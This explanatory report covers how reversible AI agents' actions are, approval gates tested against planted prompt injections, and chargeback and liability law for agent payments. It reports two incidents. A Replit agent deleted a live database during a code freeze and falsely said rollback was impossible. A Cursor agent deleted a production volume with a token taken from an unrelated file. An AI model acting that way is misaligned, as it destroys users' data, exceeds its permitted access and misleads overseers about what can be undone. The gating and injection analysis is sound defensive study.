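If software could tell in advance which actions are easy to undo, it could let an agent take those freely and ask the user about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi designed five classes for this purpose, from R0 to R4.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading a database |
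| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify the user | Saving a version of a project in Git, a version-control system |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
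| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act without permission | Sending content to outsiders |

A booking with free cancellation fits R2, but a nonrefundable one fits only if the user is willing to lose the full price. The class therefore depends on the cancellation term, which the agent overlooked in version A.

Waghmare and Sufi then compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. With help from AI, they assigned 333 tools to R0, 31 to R1, 18 to R2, 39 to R3 and 115 to R4. Over half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4 by default, but the software can adjust the class to the details of a request. It treats any tool it does not recognize as irreversible.

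These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, or 51%, matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI model had proposed them, so the review was not independent and the 51% is not an accuracy rate. Some disagreements came from unclear definitions, such as whether an action becomes irreversible if it might send someone a notification, so two companies using the same five classes could easily sort the same tool differently.

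MCP already lets developers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but not as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks to the five classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools.

#### Testing the classes on recorded runs

To see how the classes would work as a gate, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, the test designers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. Waghmare and Sufi counted the points at which the agent would have paused to ask the user under different rules.

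A simple rule is to ask the user before any action that writes or changes something. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" uses the five classes and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard prompts the user before every action that could send data out, unless the user has approved the destination. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

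| Rule | Attack actions it would pause, out of 29 | Requests for approval in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with saved copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, but with nine more requests. It caught those 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can pass information to a site through the address it opens. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simple rule. The gain seems to come from tracking where data might go rather than from identifying which actions are reversible.

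The classes also spared users few interruptions. The guard would have interrupted them about 1.6 times per ordinary run, almost exactly as often as the simple rule. Saving copies of private files beforehand, so that the agent could edit them freely, prevented only one interruption.

A pause also does not always prevent an attack, because users often approve dangerous requests, as they did in the experiments on approval prompts. The replay could not show what users would have decided or what the agent would have done after a refusal. It covered one model and left out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not trace to a single action.

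The classification software gave the expected class in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the same rules that the software follows, so the checks could not reveal a bad rule. The registry lists saving a version in Git as restorable, but tests of the actual undo commands showed that the documented undo lost part of the project's state when the user was in the middle of merging two versions.

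#### Searching for an undo in advance

POLAR, the gate from Kang and colleagues, checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person first writes down which other action reverses or compensates for its effects. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and blocks the change if it finds none.

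Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. For a compensating step, the score is *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is the rule writer's confidence in the rule and *l* reflects what the user would lose, such as a cancellation fee. With *w* = 0.95 and *l* = 0.10, the score is 0.855. An irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

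On simulated airline tasks, POLAR raised average scores by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models and lowered them for the two strongest. The search for an undo probably did not cause these gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version with almost all the airline rules switched off, and it refused nearly every change. That version raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests. A weak model may therefore do just as well if software stops it from changing anything.

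The losses on retail tasks suggest that a gate that blocks irreversible actions can also block remedies. For the model whose score fell most, the gate refused 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them, because the rules classify both as irreversible. Returns are a normal request from shoppers and the usual way to undo a bad purchase.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

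The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer, Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes but discarded everything done after the chosen point. Lemkin had a usable record and the power to restore it, so the main obstacle was the agent's false statement. An agent's word is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether its own mistake can be undone.

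SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive promised better rollback and separate databases for development and live use. According to its *Data recovery* page, Replit now keeps seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans, so customers can use it to undo a mistake only if they discover the mistake within that time.

The second case was harder to reverse. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with a login credential during a routine job in the company's test environment. As founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access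 token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and both disappeared within nine seconds.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people were arriving to collect their cars. Recent customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them, because rolling back the database had no effect on Stripe.

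Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who have not set up their own, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The earlier state had therefore survived, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's staff, which would put the deletion in R3, not R1. Any bookings customers had entered into the older copy since Friday would also have needed merging into the recovered database.

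Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay would have saved PocketOS, but it does not cover data deleted while the volume itself stays in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer describes wiping a live database this way, with a command inside the database. The customer had no backups, and the first reply was that Railway could do nothing. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to look into the case.

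## How payments are reversed

Railway could recover PocketOS's data because it ran the storage. No single company has that much control over a card payment. Once the money has reached the hotel, getting it back requires either the hotel's consent or a procedure that can override its refusal.

### Asking for a refund

The simplest reversal is a refund from the merchant. The merchant sends a credit through the acquirer to the issuer, which adds it to the user's account. A merchant can do this for any reason, including an agent's mistake, and nobody has to prove who was at fault. The merchant can also refuse, so the hotel in version A may choose to keep the $280.

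Visa's (2024) rulebook for its member banks requires a cardholder to approach the merchant before the issuer can dispute a canceled booking. If the card only guarantees a reservation and the guest tries to cancel within 24 hours of receiving the confirmation, the issuer can dispute a later no-show charge. This does not help if the agent paid for the room in advance. Visa also lets issuers enforce European consumers' right to cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but not for travel bookings.

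### One dispute from complaint to ruling

If the hotel refuses, the user can ask the issuer for a chargeback, which Visa calls a dispute. Suppose the user in version A cancels three weeks after booking, gets no refund, and tells the issuer that the hotel's website never showed the cancellation terms. The issuer files the dispute under condition 13.7, the reason code for canceled merchandise and services. This condition applies only if the hotel did not properly disclose its cancellation policy or did not follow the policy it disclosed.

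The user's complaint about the website is therefore essential. If the agent overlooked clearly stated terms, the issuer has no ground for a dispute. Visa's June 2024 guide for merchants lists dispute conditions ranging from counterfeit cards to duplicate charges, and none covers a buyer's agent that chose badly. Even an agent that pays twice after a crash may not meet the duplicate-charge condition, because the guide describes merchants who enter one sale more than once, whereas the agent has placed two orders.

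The user also has to choose between claiming that the booking was fraud and using condition 13.7, which excludes any payment that the cardholder describes as fraudulent.

The issuer normally waits 15 days after the cancellation before filing a dispute. It must file within 120 days of either the payment or the planned stay, and no later than 540 days after the payment. Someone who books in January for a trip in August can therefore still dispute the charge in October. The dispute then goes through up to five steps.

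| Step | Time limit | Who holds the $280 afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer files the dispute | 120 days from the payment or the stay | The issuer; the acquirer takes the money from the hotel's account |
| The acquirer responds with the hotel's evidence | 30 days | The acquirer, which can credit the hotel again |
| The issuer tries again, usually with new information ("pre-arbitration") | 30 days | The acquirer |
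| The acquirer accepts or declines | 30 days | The issuer if the acquirer accepts, otherwise the acquirer |
| The issuer asks Visa to decide ("arbitration") | 10 days | The side that wins |

These limits come from Visa's April 2024 rules. Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025), a guide from a company that handles disputes for merchants, lists the same limits. If both banks use all their time, 100 days pass between the filing and the request for a ruling.

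The user may see little of this. Issuers often credit the customer's account while a dispute is open and take the credit back if the dispute fails. The user can therefore have $280 to spend while the acquirer holds the disputed $280.

The hotel's best evidence would be its checkout page. Visa accepts a cancellation policy as properly disclosed if the customer had to click to accept it before the final checkout, or if it appeared near the button that submitted the order. A link to the policy on a separate page is enough if the link forms part of the acceptance. An agent that ticks the box may therefore give the hotel the proof it needs to defeat the user's claim. Consumer law is less settled. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that disclosure statutes do not clearly address whether an agent can receive a notice or consent to it for a consumer.

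#### Deadlines and fees

A bank that misses a deadline loses the dispute by default. The merchant has less time than the bank because payment processors set earlier deadlines. According to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*, since April 2025 a US merchant has paid nothing to accept a Visa dispute within 10 days, between $0.50 and $3 to accept it after that, and $7 if it doesn't respond within 30 days. Ignoring a pre-arbitration message costs $15.

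Arbitration is far more expensive. Chargeflow puts Visa's fee for a ruling at $600, more than twice the price of the room, so a $280 dispute is unlikely to get that far. The side with less patience or fewer staff may give up first, even if it has the better case.

Mastercard's process is similar but slower. According to a guide from the acquirer Elavon, the merchant's side has 45 days to rebut a dispute, and the issuer has 45 days to open pre-arbitration. Elavon then has 30 days to respond, and the issuer has 10 days to escalate.

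#### Claims of fraud

A user might describe version B or C as fraud, and Visa handles fraud claims in a different order. The issuer's filing takes the money from the acquirer, which has 30 days to contest the claim. The issuer then has 30 days to answer, and the acquirer has 10 more days to ask for arbitration. The issuer holds the money until it accepts responsibility or loses, so the merchant's side has to pursue the case to recover it. In the dispute over cancellation terms, the acquirer gets the money back as soon as it responds, and the issuer has to pursue the case.

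Visa generally protects a merchant from fraud disputes if the merchant used Visa Secure, a service that checks a shopper's identity with the card issuer, and the check succeeded. The issuer then has to absorb the loss or hold the user responsible for the payment.

In Version C, if the fraudster took a card payment for a room that doesn't exist, the issuer can instead file a dispute for services not received, which avoids an argument over whether the agent had authority to pay. If the fraudster has emptied the merchant account by then, the acquirer has to cover the loss, so the user can recover the money even if nobody has caught the fraudster.

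### What a chargeback leaves undone

A successful chargeback returns only the disputed amount. In version C, the user may arrive late at night with no room and have to pay more for another one nearby. The issuer can dispute the $280 charge, but not the extra cost of the second room, the taxi fare or any loss from the missed meeting.

The Consumer Bankers Association imagines a shopper who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them, about 20 apples. Under condition 13.7, the cardholder has to return goods that have already shipped, and the issuer can claim only the value of what is returned. A store can resell a returned kettle, but it will probably throw away the apples. If it refunds the shopper anyway, it bears the cost of fruit that it picked and delivered as ordered.

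A chargeback also does not identify the fault. A reason code describes the type of complaint, such as a canceled booking, and the two banks then argue over whether the complaint meets Visa's conditions, without the AI provider taking part. If the hotel misses its deadline, the user wins, even if the agent misread a clear page. The hotel's records will then show a lost dispute but not the agent's error.

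### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, give US consumers a separate procedure for errors in electronic transfers, including debit card payments and bank transfers. The user's own bank decides the claim, and the user does not have to approach the merchant first.

Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out the timetable:

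1. The bank must receive notice within 60 days after it sends the statement that first shows the error. A phone call is enough to start, although the bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days.
2. The bank must begin promptly. It cannot wait for a police report or make the customer dispute the charge with the merchant first.
3. It has 10 business days to finish, or 20 if the payment took place within 30 days of the first deposit into the account.
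4. If it needs longer, it can generally take 45 calendar days in total, but only if it provisionally credits the account with the disputed amount and lets the customer use the money. For purchases with a debit card at the point of sale, transfers that start abroad and new accounts, the limit is 90 days.
5. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report the result within three business days of finishing.

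The bank may hold back up to $50 of the provisional credit if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized. If it finds no error, it can take the credit back but must explain its findings in writing. For the next five business days, it must also honor checks and scheduled payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

The procedure is faster than a chargeback and often easier on the customer, since the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. But it covers a narrower set of problems. Errors include unauthorized transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes. For example, the bank makes an error if it sends the hotel $820 instead of $280. In version A, the hotel received the $280 that the agent ordered, so the user has no obvious claim. In version B, the user's claim depends on whether the law treats the $900 payment as unauthorized.

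When a user pays by debit card, the bank may have to credit the user under Regulation E and can then try to recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. Banks have fewer ways to recover money sent by an ordinary transfer over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most US payroll and many bill payments. The Consumer Bankers Association describes chargeback rights and reversibility on ACH as limited. A bank that has to refund its customer may therefore bear the loss.

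Credit cards come under another rule, Regulation Z, which lets consumers dispute charges for goods or services that did not arrive or arrived damaged. Those grounds do not cover a usable room provided on the right night.

#### Recalling an instant payment

Instant transfers reach the recipient within seconds. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, introduced a US service in 2017, and the Federal Reserve followed in 2023. These payments are final once they arrive. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money but can't require it to. A hotel that received a duplicate payment might agree, but a fraudster will probably have moved the money before the request arrives.

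Even after a payment is final between the banks, the user keeps their rights against the bank that sent it. Regulation E also covers consumers' instant payments, so that bank may have to refund an unauthorized transfer that it cannot recover.

### Payments with no dispute process

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It moves over a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, and sending one does not require a card network or an acquirer. The company Coinbase has promoted x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web with stablecoins. The protocol uses "402 Payment Required," a response code that the web's designers reserved long ago.

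In an x402 purchase, the agent asks a server for something, such as a page of flight data, and the server replies with a price and payment details. The agent sends a signed stablecoin payment, and the server delivers the data once it or a helper service has verified the payment. The payment settles almost at once and costs little, which suits an agent making hundreds of small purchases. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, x402 had no mechanism for reversals or chargebacks as of January 2026.

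A merchant can still give a refund by sending a second payment back, but the user has no issuer that can force a refund. This hardly matters for a page of data that costs a cent, but it matters more for a hotel room. The association also says it is unclear how far Regulation E covers cryptocurrency.

The user may not know which payment rail the agent chose. If a hotel charged $280 by card and $274 in stablecoins, an agent told to find the lowest price could save the user $6 but give up the ability to request a chargeback. Some participants at the association's 2025 symposium feared a "race to the bottom," in which new rails attract merchants and AI providers by limiting what they owe to consumers. Merchants pay for card protections through the fees on every card sale.

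#### Adding escrow

Escrow is one way to restore some protection. Developers can write a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves money when certain conditions are met. The agent would pay the $280 into the contract instead of directly to the hotel, and the contract would release the money to the hotel after check-in or return it if nobody checked in.

A blockchain has no record of who stayed in a hotel room, so someone has to report the stay to the contract. The fraudster in version C can lie if the hotel confirms the check-in, and a dishonest guest can stay and keep the money if confirmation is left to the guest. A trusted third party could decide, but it would need staff, time and evidence from both sides, much like a card network. Escrow also delays payment to the merchant, which removes one of the payment rail's main attractions.

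Even a well-run escrow would not help with version A, because the hotel has the room ready and the guest can check in. Escrow would help most in version C, but only if the agent insists on it before paying.

### What each rail offers the hotel user

The table assumes that the hotel in versions A and B described the room accurately. "If unauthorized" means that the remedy depends on how the law treats the agent's authority.

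| Rail | A: $280, nonrefundable | B: $900 | C: fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Refund if the hotel agrees | Refund if the hotel agrees; fraud claim if unauthorized | Chargeback for services not received, or a fraud claim |
| Debit card | Refund if the hotel agrees | Same, plus Regulation E if unauthorized | Chargeback, plus Regulation E if unauthorized |
| ACH transfer | Refund if the hotel agrees | Same, plus Regulation E if unauthorized | Regulation E if unauthorized |
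| Instant transfer | Refund if the hotel agrees | Same, plus Regulation E if unauthorized | A recall request, plus Regulation E if unauthorized |
| Stablecoin, including x402 | Refund if the hotel agrees | Refund if the hotel agrees; Regulation E unclear | Escrow, if the agent used it; Regulation E unclear |

The choice of payment rail matters most in version C and hardly at all in version A, where the user depends on the hotel's goodwill however the agent paid.

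### Thousands of identical disputes

Banks and merchants handle disputes one payment at a time, but a single software fault can affect thousands of users at once. The Consumer Bankers Association warned in January 2026 that agents could overwhelm dispute systems, which the industry designed for purchases by people. It was particularly concerned about an agent that makes the same wrong purchase for all its users.

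Suppose a faulty update makes an agent book the wrong weekend for 5,000 users of one travel site, at $280 each, or $1.4 million in total. If every user complained to their card issuer and every issuer filed a dispute, this would add little to Visa's overall dispute volume. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, or about 5,000 every 25 minutes.

The travel site would have to answer each of the 5,000 disputes within 30 days or lose it, even though they all involve the same clearly stated terms. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025* estimates that a US financial institution spends $9.08 to $10.32 on each dispute, so the banks that issued the cards would spend about $50,000 in total. Mastercard sells dispute services, so it has a reason to emphasize the cost.

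Visa's rules make it hard to decide such cases together. A bank can combine up to 10 payments in one arbitration case, but they must all involve the same card, acquirer, merchant, location and condition. Here every booking is on a different user's card, so each dispute would need its own case. If all 5,000 went to arbitration, the ruling fees would come to $3 million, more than twice the value of the bookings.

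The wave of disputes could also penalize the wrong party. Visa monitors merchants whose fraud and disputes exceed a set share of their sales, and lowered that threshold from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026, according to Solidgate's *Visa chargeback rules*. Monitoring starts at 1,500 disputes, and merchants in the program can pay around $8 for each disputed or fraudulent payment. If the travel site took 200,000 Visa payments that month, the 5,000 disputes alone would put it at 2.5%. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) gives lower thresholds of 0.5% and 0.7% for acquirers, the merchants' banks, so the site's bank would also have reason to press for fewer disputes.

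Issuers can also be charged for disputes. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* describes a $5 fee on US issuers for each dispute above set thresholds, once their ratio of disputes to sales exceeds 150% of the regional average. These charges discourage carelessness by merchants and overly ready filing by banks, but they do not penalize the AI provider whose update caused the problem.

Automation may reduce some of the work of handling disputes. Visa introduced AI tools in 2026 that summarize merchants' documents for issuers and fill in response forms for acquirers, according to its announcement. Merchants can also settle some disputes automatically through the Rapid Dispute Resolution service. But faster handling could lead to more disputes, particularly if agents start filing them for users instead of contacting the merchant.

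A bulk refund would be simpler than 5,000 separate disputes. Once the travel site or the AI provider has traced the fault to one update, it can identify the affected bookings and refund them all. The merchant has to act before the disputes begin, because a refund sent during a chargeback can pay the same customer twice. Elavon tells merchants not to start a refund once a chargeback is under way.

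## When the law treats an agent's payment as authorized

Before refunding a payment, a bank usually has to ask whether the customer authorized it, because the strongest legal rights to a refund cover only unauthorized transactions. A travel site can refund 5,000 bookings without asking this. The legal test for authorization differs between debit cards, credit cards and business accounts, and between countries. Every version now in force predates AI agents that can spend money.

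### Debit cards and bank transfers in the US

Under Regulation E, a transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. Actual authority is permission the consumer gave, rather than permission an outsider might assume the consumer gave.

The Consumer Bankers Association says a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer is capped at $50 if the consumer reports the problem within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if the consumer takes longer but reports it within 60 days. After that, there is no cap for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, does not increase the consumer's liability. The bank bears the burden of proof.

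The definition has a large exception for transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, says in its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* that a consumer who gives a family member or coworker an access device and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

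Suppose a father lends his son a debit card for $50 of groceries and the son buys a $900 games console. The father bears the $900 loss because the law treats the purchase as authorized, and the caps on liability apply only to unauthorized transfers. If he tells the bank that evening that his son may no longer use the card, the bank becomes responsible for anything the son buys the next day, but not for the console. The bank has the burden of proof, but this hardly helps the father because the bank only has to show that he handed over the card.

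If an AI agent is in the same position as the son, the user bears the loss in version B (the $900 hotel room). That conclusion depends on several premises, some weaker than others.

### Whether the exception reaches an AI agent

The credential has to be an access device. The CFPB's comment lists debit cards, PINs, telephone transfer codes and other means a consumer may use to initiate a transfer. A bank login clearly qualifies. A token that works only for one agent is less certain, because the user cannot pay with it directly. A bank could argue that the user pays with the token through the agent, much as people pay by phone with a substitute card number they never see. That argument seems persuasive, so most tokens probably qualify.

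The user must also have furnished the device. Someone who types a bank password into an agent's browser has clearly done so. With a ChatGPT Wallet token, the card network supplies the credential, so the user never hands it over. A bank would say that adding a card to the wallet counts as furnishing the device. That would be harder to argue if the agent picked up a credential nobody gave it, as the PocketOS agent did with an access token from an unrelated file. If a user asks an agent only to compare hotel prices, and it finds a debit card saved in the browser and books a room, the user has not furnished the card for that booking.

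The comment on exceeding authority refers to a "person," which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. Software does not qualify, but the company that runs it does. When an AI provider's servers submit the payment, a bank can argue that the provider is the person who received access and exceeded its authority. The bank cannot make this argument if the user runs an open-source agent on their own laptop.

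Losing that argument may not hurt the bank. If no other person initiated the payment, the natural conclusion is that the consumer did, using software as a tool. The transfer then fails the first condition in the definition, so it is not unauthorized. The user in version B therefore loses either way, because treating the provider as a person leads to the exception and treating the agent as a tool makes the payment the user's own.

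The law could still treat the payment as unauthorized in narrow circumstances. The user would have to show that the AI provider initiated the payment and that the user never furnished the provider with an access device. Wallets that use tokens come closest to this. The outcome would then depend on whether the provider had actual authority, and the user gave none for a $900 room. But the user would also have to show that the payment brought them no benefit, which is impossible once they have spent a night in the room.

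The user in version A could try the same argument, since the instruction was to book a refundable room, but it is weaker there. The user did authorize a payment of up to $300 to a hotel, and the cancellation terms are part of the contract with the hotel, not the transfer.

#### When someone hijacks the agent

A CFPB comment treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. In version C, planted text could lead to a loss in two ways, and the comment fits one much better than the other.

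The agent might send the user's debit card number to the fraudster, who then spends the money. The fraudster is then a person who holds the device and got it by deception. The bank could object that the fraudster got it from the agent and not "from the consumer," but that objection is weak if the agent's acts count as the user's.

The agent might instead pay the fraudster directly. The comment does not apply by its terms in that case, because the fraudster never holds the card number. The user can argue that the fraudster initiated the payment and used the agent only to submit it, as a criminal might use malware. The bank can reply that the agent is the user's tool, so the case resembles one in which a fraudster talks a consumer into sending money. Banks generally treat such a payment as authorized. Under the comments, a withdrawal that a consumer makes at an ATM under threat is unauthorized,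 but no similar comment covers a withdrawal that a consumer makes because of a lie.

If a bank tries to defeat this claim by calling the agent a tool, it makes it easier for other users to argue that a leaked card number came "from the consumer." The user's rights may also depend on technical details of the attack that neither the user nor the bank can see.

#### Other ways to pay

Some agents spend from a wallet that the user fills in advance. The CFPB's comments distinguish a wallet that only stores credentials for other accounts from one that can hold money. A wallet that holds money can count as a prepaid account if its main function is to pay many unrelated merchants or to send money to other people. The wallet's provider may then have to give the user the protections of Regulation E. The transfer that filled the wallet has to be considered separately, because the user made it.

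A standing instruction to an agent usually does not set up what Regulation E calls a preauthorized transfer. That term covers only payments that recur at substantially regular intervals without further action by the consumer, such as a monthly bill. The user can stop such a payment by telling the bank at least three business days ahead. This right does not apply when an agent buys a flight whenever the fare drops below $200, because those payments do not recur at regular intervals.

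The law may treat a bank's own AI agent differently. Under the comment, a consumer bears no liability for an erroneous or fraudulent transfer by a bank employee. The comment does not mention software, but it would be odd if a bank could shift these losses to customers by replacing an employee with a program.

### How settled the question is

Published opinions differ. Goodwin wrote in June 2026 that the question between users and their banks is "largely settled." It says users who share their credentials with someone else, "human or AI," are responsible for the resulting payments unless they had already told the bank that the permission was withdrawn, or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association was more cautious in January, even though the banks it represents would benefit from Goodwin's reading. It asked whether authorizing an agent amounts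 to providing it with an access device, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or someone compromises it.

Goodwin's briefing cites no ruling on an AI agent. It is mainly about disputes between users and AI providers, so it covers banks in only a few sentences, and its phrase "human or AI" rests on the assumption that a comment about persons also applies to software. Its conclusion still holds for the simplest case, in which a user gives an agent a bank login and the agent overspends, because the user bears the loss whether the agent is treated as a person or a tool. The conclusion is much less certain for tokens, credentials that an agent finds by itself, and prompt injection.

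The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not allow consumers to sign away their rights under it, so the large US banks that warned customers they would bear the loss from an agent's errors or a hacker's attack cannot shift that loss to them by contract. The warning is correct only where the statute already puts the loss on the customer. Goodwin points out that banks can restrict or forbid the use of their credentials with agents. Such a ban may prevent some losses, but it does not make an unauthorized transfer authorized.

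The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank. A user who discovers the $900 booking should call the bank as well as disconnect the agent, because changing a setting in the AI provider's app does not by itself notify the bank.

### Credit cards in the US

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, or to the amount charged before the cardholder notifies the issuer if that is less. The issuer has to prove that the use was authorized. The major card networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, but that promise also depends on what counts as unauthorized.

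This test is broader than Regulation E's. A payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. In the hotel errand, the user gave actual authority to book a refundable room for less than $300. Implied authority covers whatever the task normally requires, such as paying a city tax at the checkout. Apparent authority depends on what the hotel could reasonably believe from the user's conduct. The user gave the agent a working card, and the hotel had no way to know about the $300 limit, so a court could find version B authorized even though the user had forbidden it. Goodwin thinks the test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The association calls this "at best, unclear."

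Under the official comments on both Regulation Z and Regulation E, a cardholder who lets someone use a card is liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. Regulation Z's comment on fraud is broader, however, because it also covers someone who initiates a transaction by fraud without obtaining the card. A user whose agent pays a fraudster directly therefore has a better claim with a credit card than with a debit card.

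Cardholders cannot claim unauthorized use if they benefited from it, and courts may read "benefit" broadly. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. That payment was enough to bar him from claiming unauthorized use, even though a different person may have made the charges.

#### Refusing a purchase

Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This right does not depend on whether the agent had authority to buy, and Goodwin says it gives users of agents more room to back out of a purchase. Goodwin also sees a risk of abuse, since a consumer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to claim that they did not accept the purchase or that the seller did not deliver it as agreed. When such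 a claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Large merchants can sometimes pass that risk to the AI provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

In version A the claim is weak because the hotel will deliver the nonrefundable room it agreed to provide. The user could argue that canceling before arrival amounts to not accepting the room, but the hotel would answer that the agent accepted its terms on the user's behalf. That answer depends on whether the agent's agreement binds the user, which is a matter of contract law.

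### Whether the booking itself is binding

A user can be entitled to a refund from the bank and still owe the hotel money. The rules on unauthorized payments cover the user's relationship with the bank, while the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers electronic contracts, including the one between the user and the hotel. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, completed UETA in 1999, and almost every state has adopted it, though New York has not.

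The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can initiate an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. As the Consumer Bankers Association notes, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the terms. The user in version A therefore cannot get out of the contract just because no human saw the word "nonrefundable." In their comments, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. They had simpler programs in mind, and the act does not address what happens when a user's own software disobeys a clear instruction.

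The act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the transaction if that system offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page. The individual must also give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from what they received. The parties cannot remove this right by contract.

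Version A fits badly because the agent, not the individual, made the error. The user could argue that if the agent's acceptance counts as the user's, the agent's mistake should too. Even then, a hotel site with a page for reviewing the order has offered a chance to correct the mistake. The argument is stronger when an agent buys through a commerce protocol and neither side has a confirmation step. Where the act's rule on errors does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake decides whether the contract stands.

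### Business accounts in the US

Regulation E protects only consumers. Wire transfers and commercial payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honor the payment, even if nobody at the firm authorized it.

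Suppose a small firm's agent reads suppliers' invoices and sends the payments. Planted text in one invoice replaces the supplier's account number, and the agent wires $40,000 to a fraudster, entering the correct one-time code. If the bank checked the code as agreed, the firm bears the loss unless it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. A firm that gave its codes to the agent will struggle to prove this.

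The agreement with the bank can also protect the firm. If the firm has told the bank in writing to refuse wires above $10,000 to new payees, and the bank sends the $40,000 anyway, the order is not binding just because the bank followed the code procedure. The parties can also agree on a procedure for catching errors such as duplicate orders. If the firm follows it and the bank does not, the bank bears the cost of a duplicate that the procedure would have caught. This could matter if an agent crashes and then pays the same invoice twice.

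### The EU rules now in force

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it, but the directive leaves the form of consent to the agreement between the payer and the bank, as the law firm Ashurst explains. That agreement can cover a series of payments, according to Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026).

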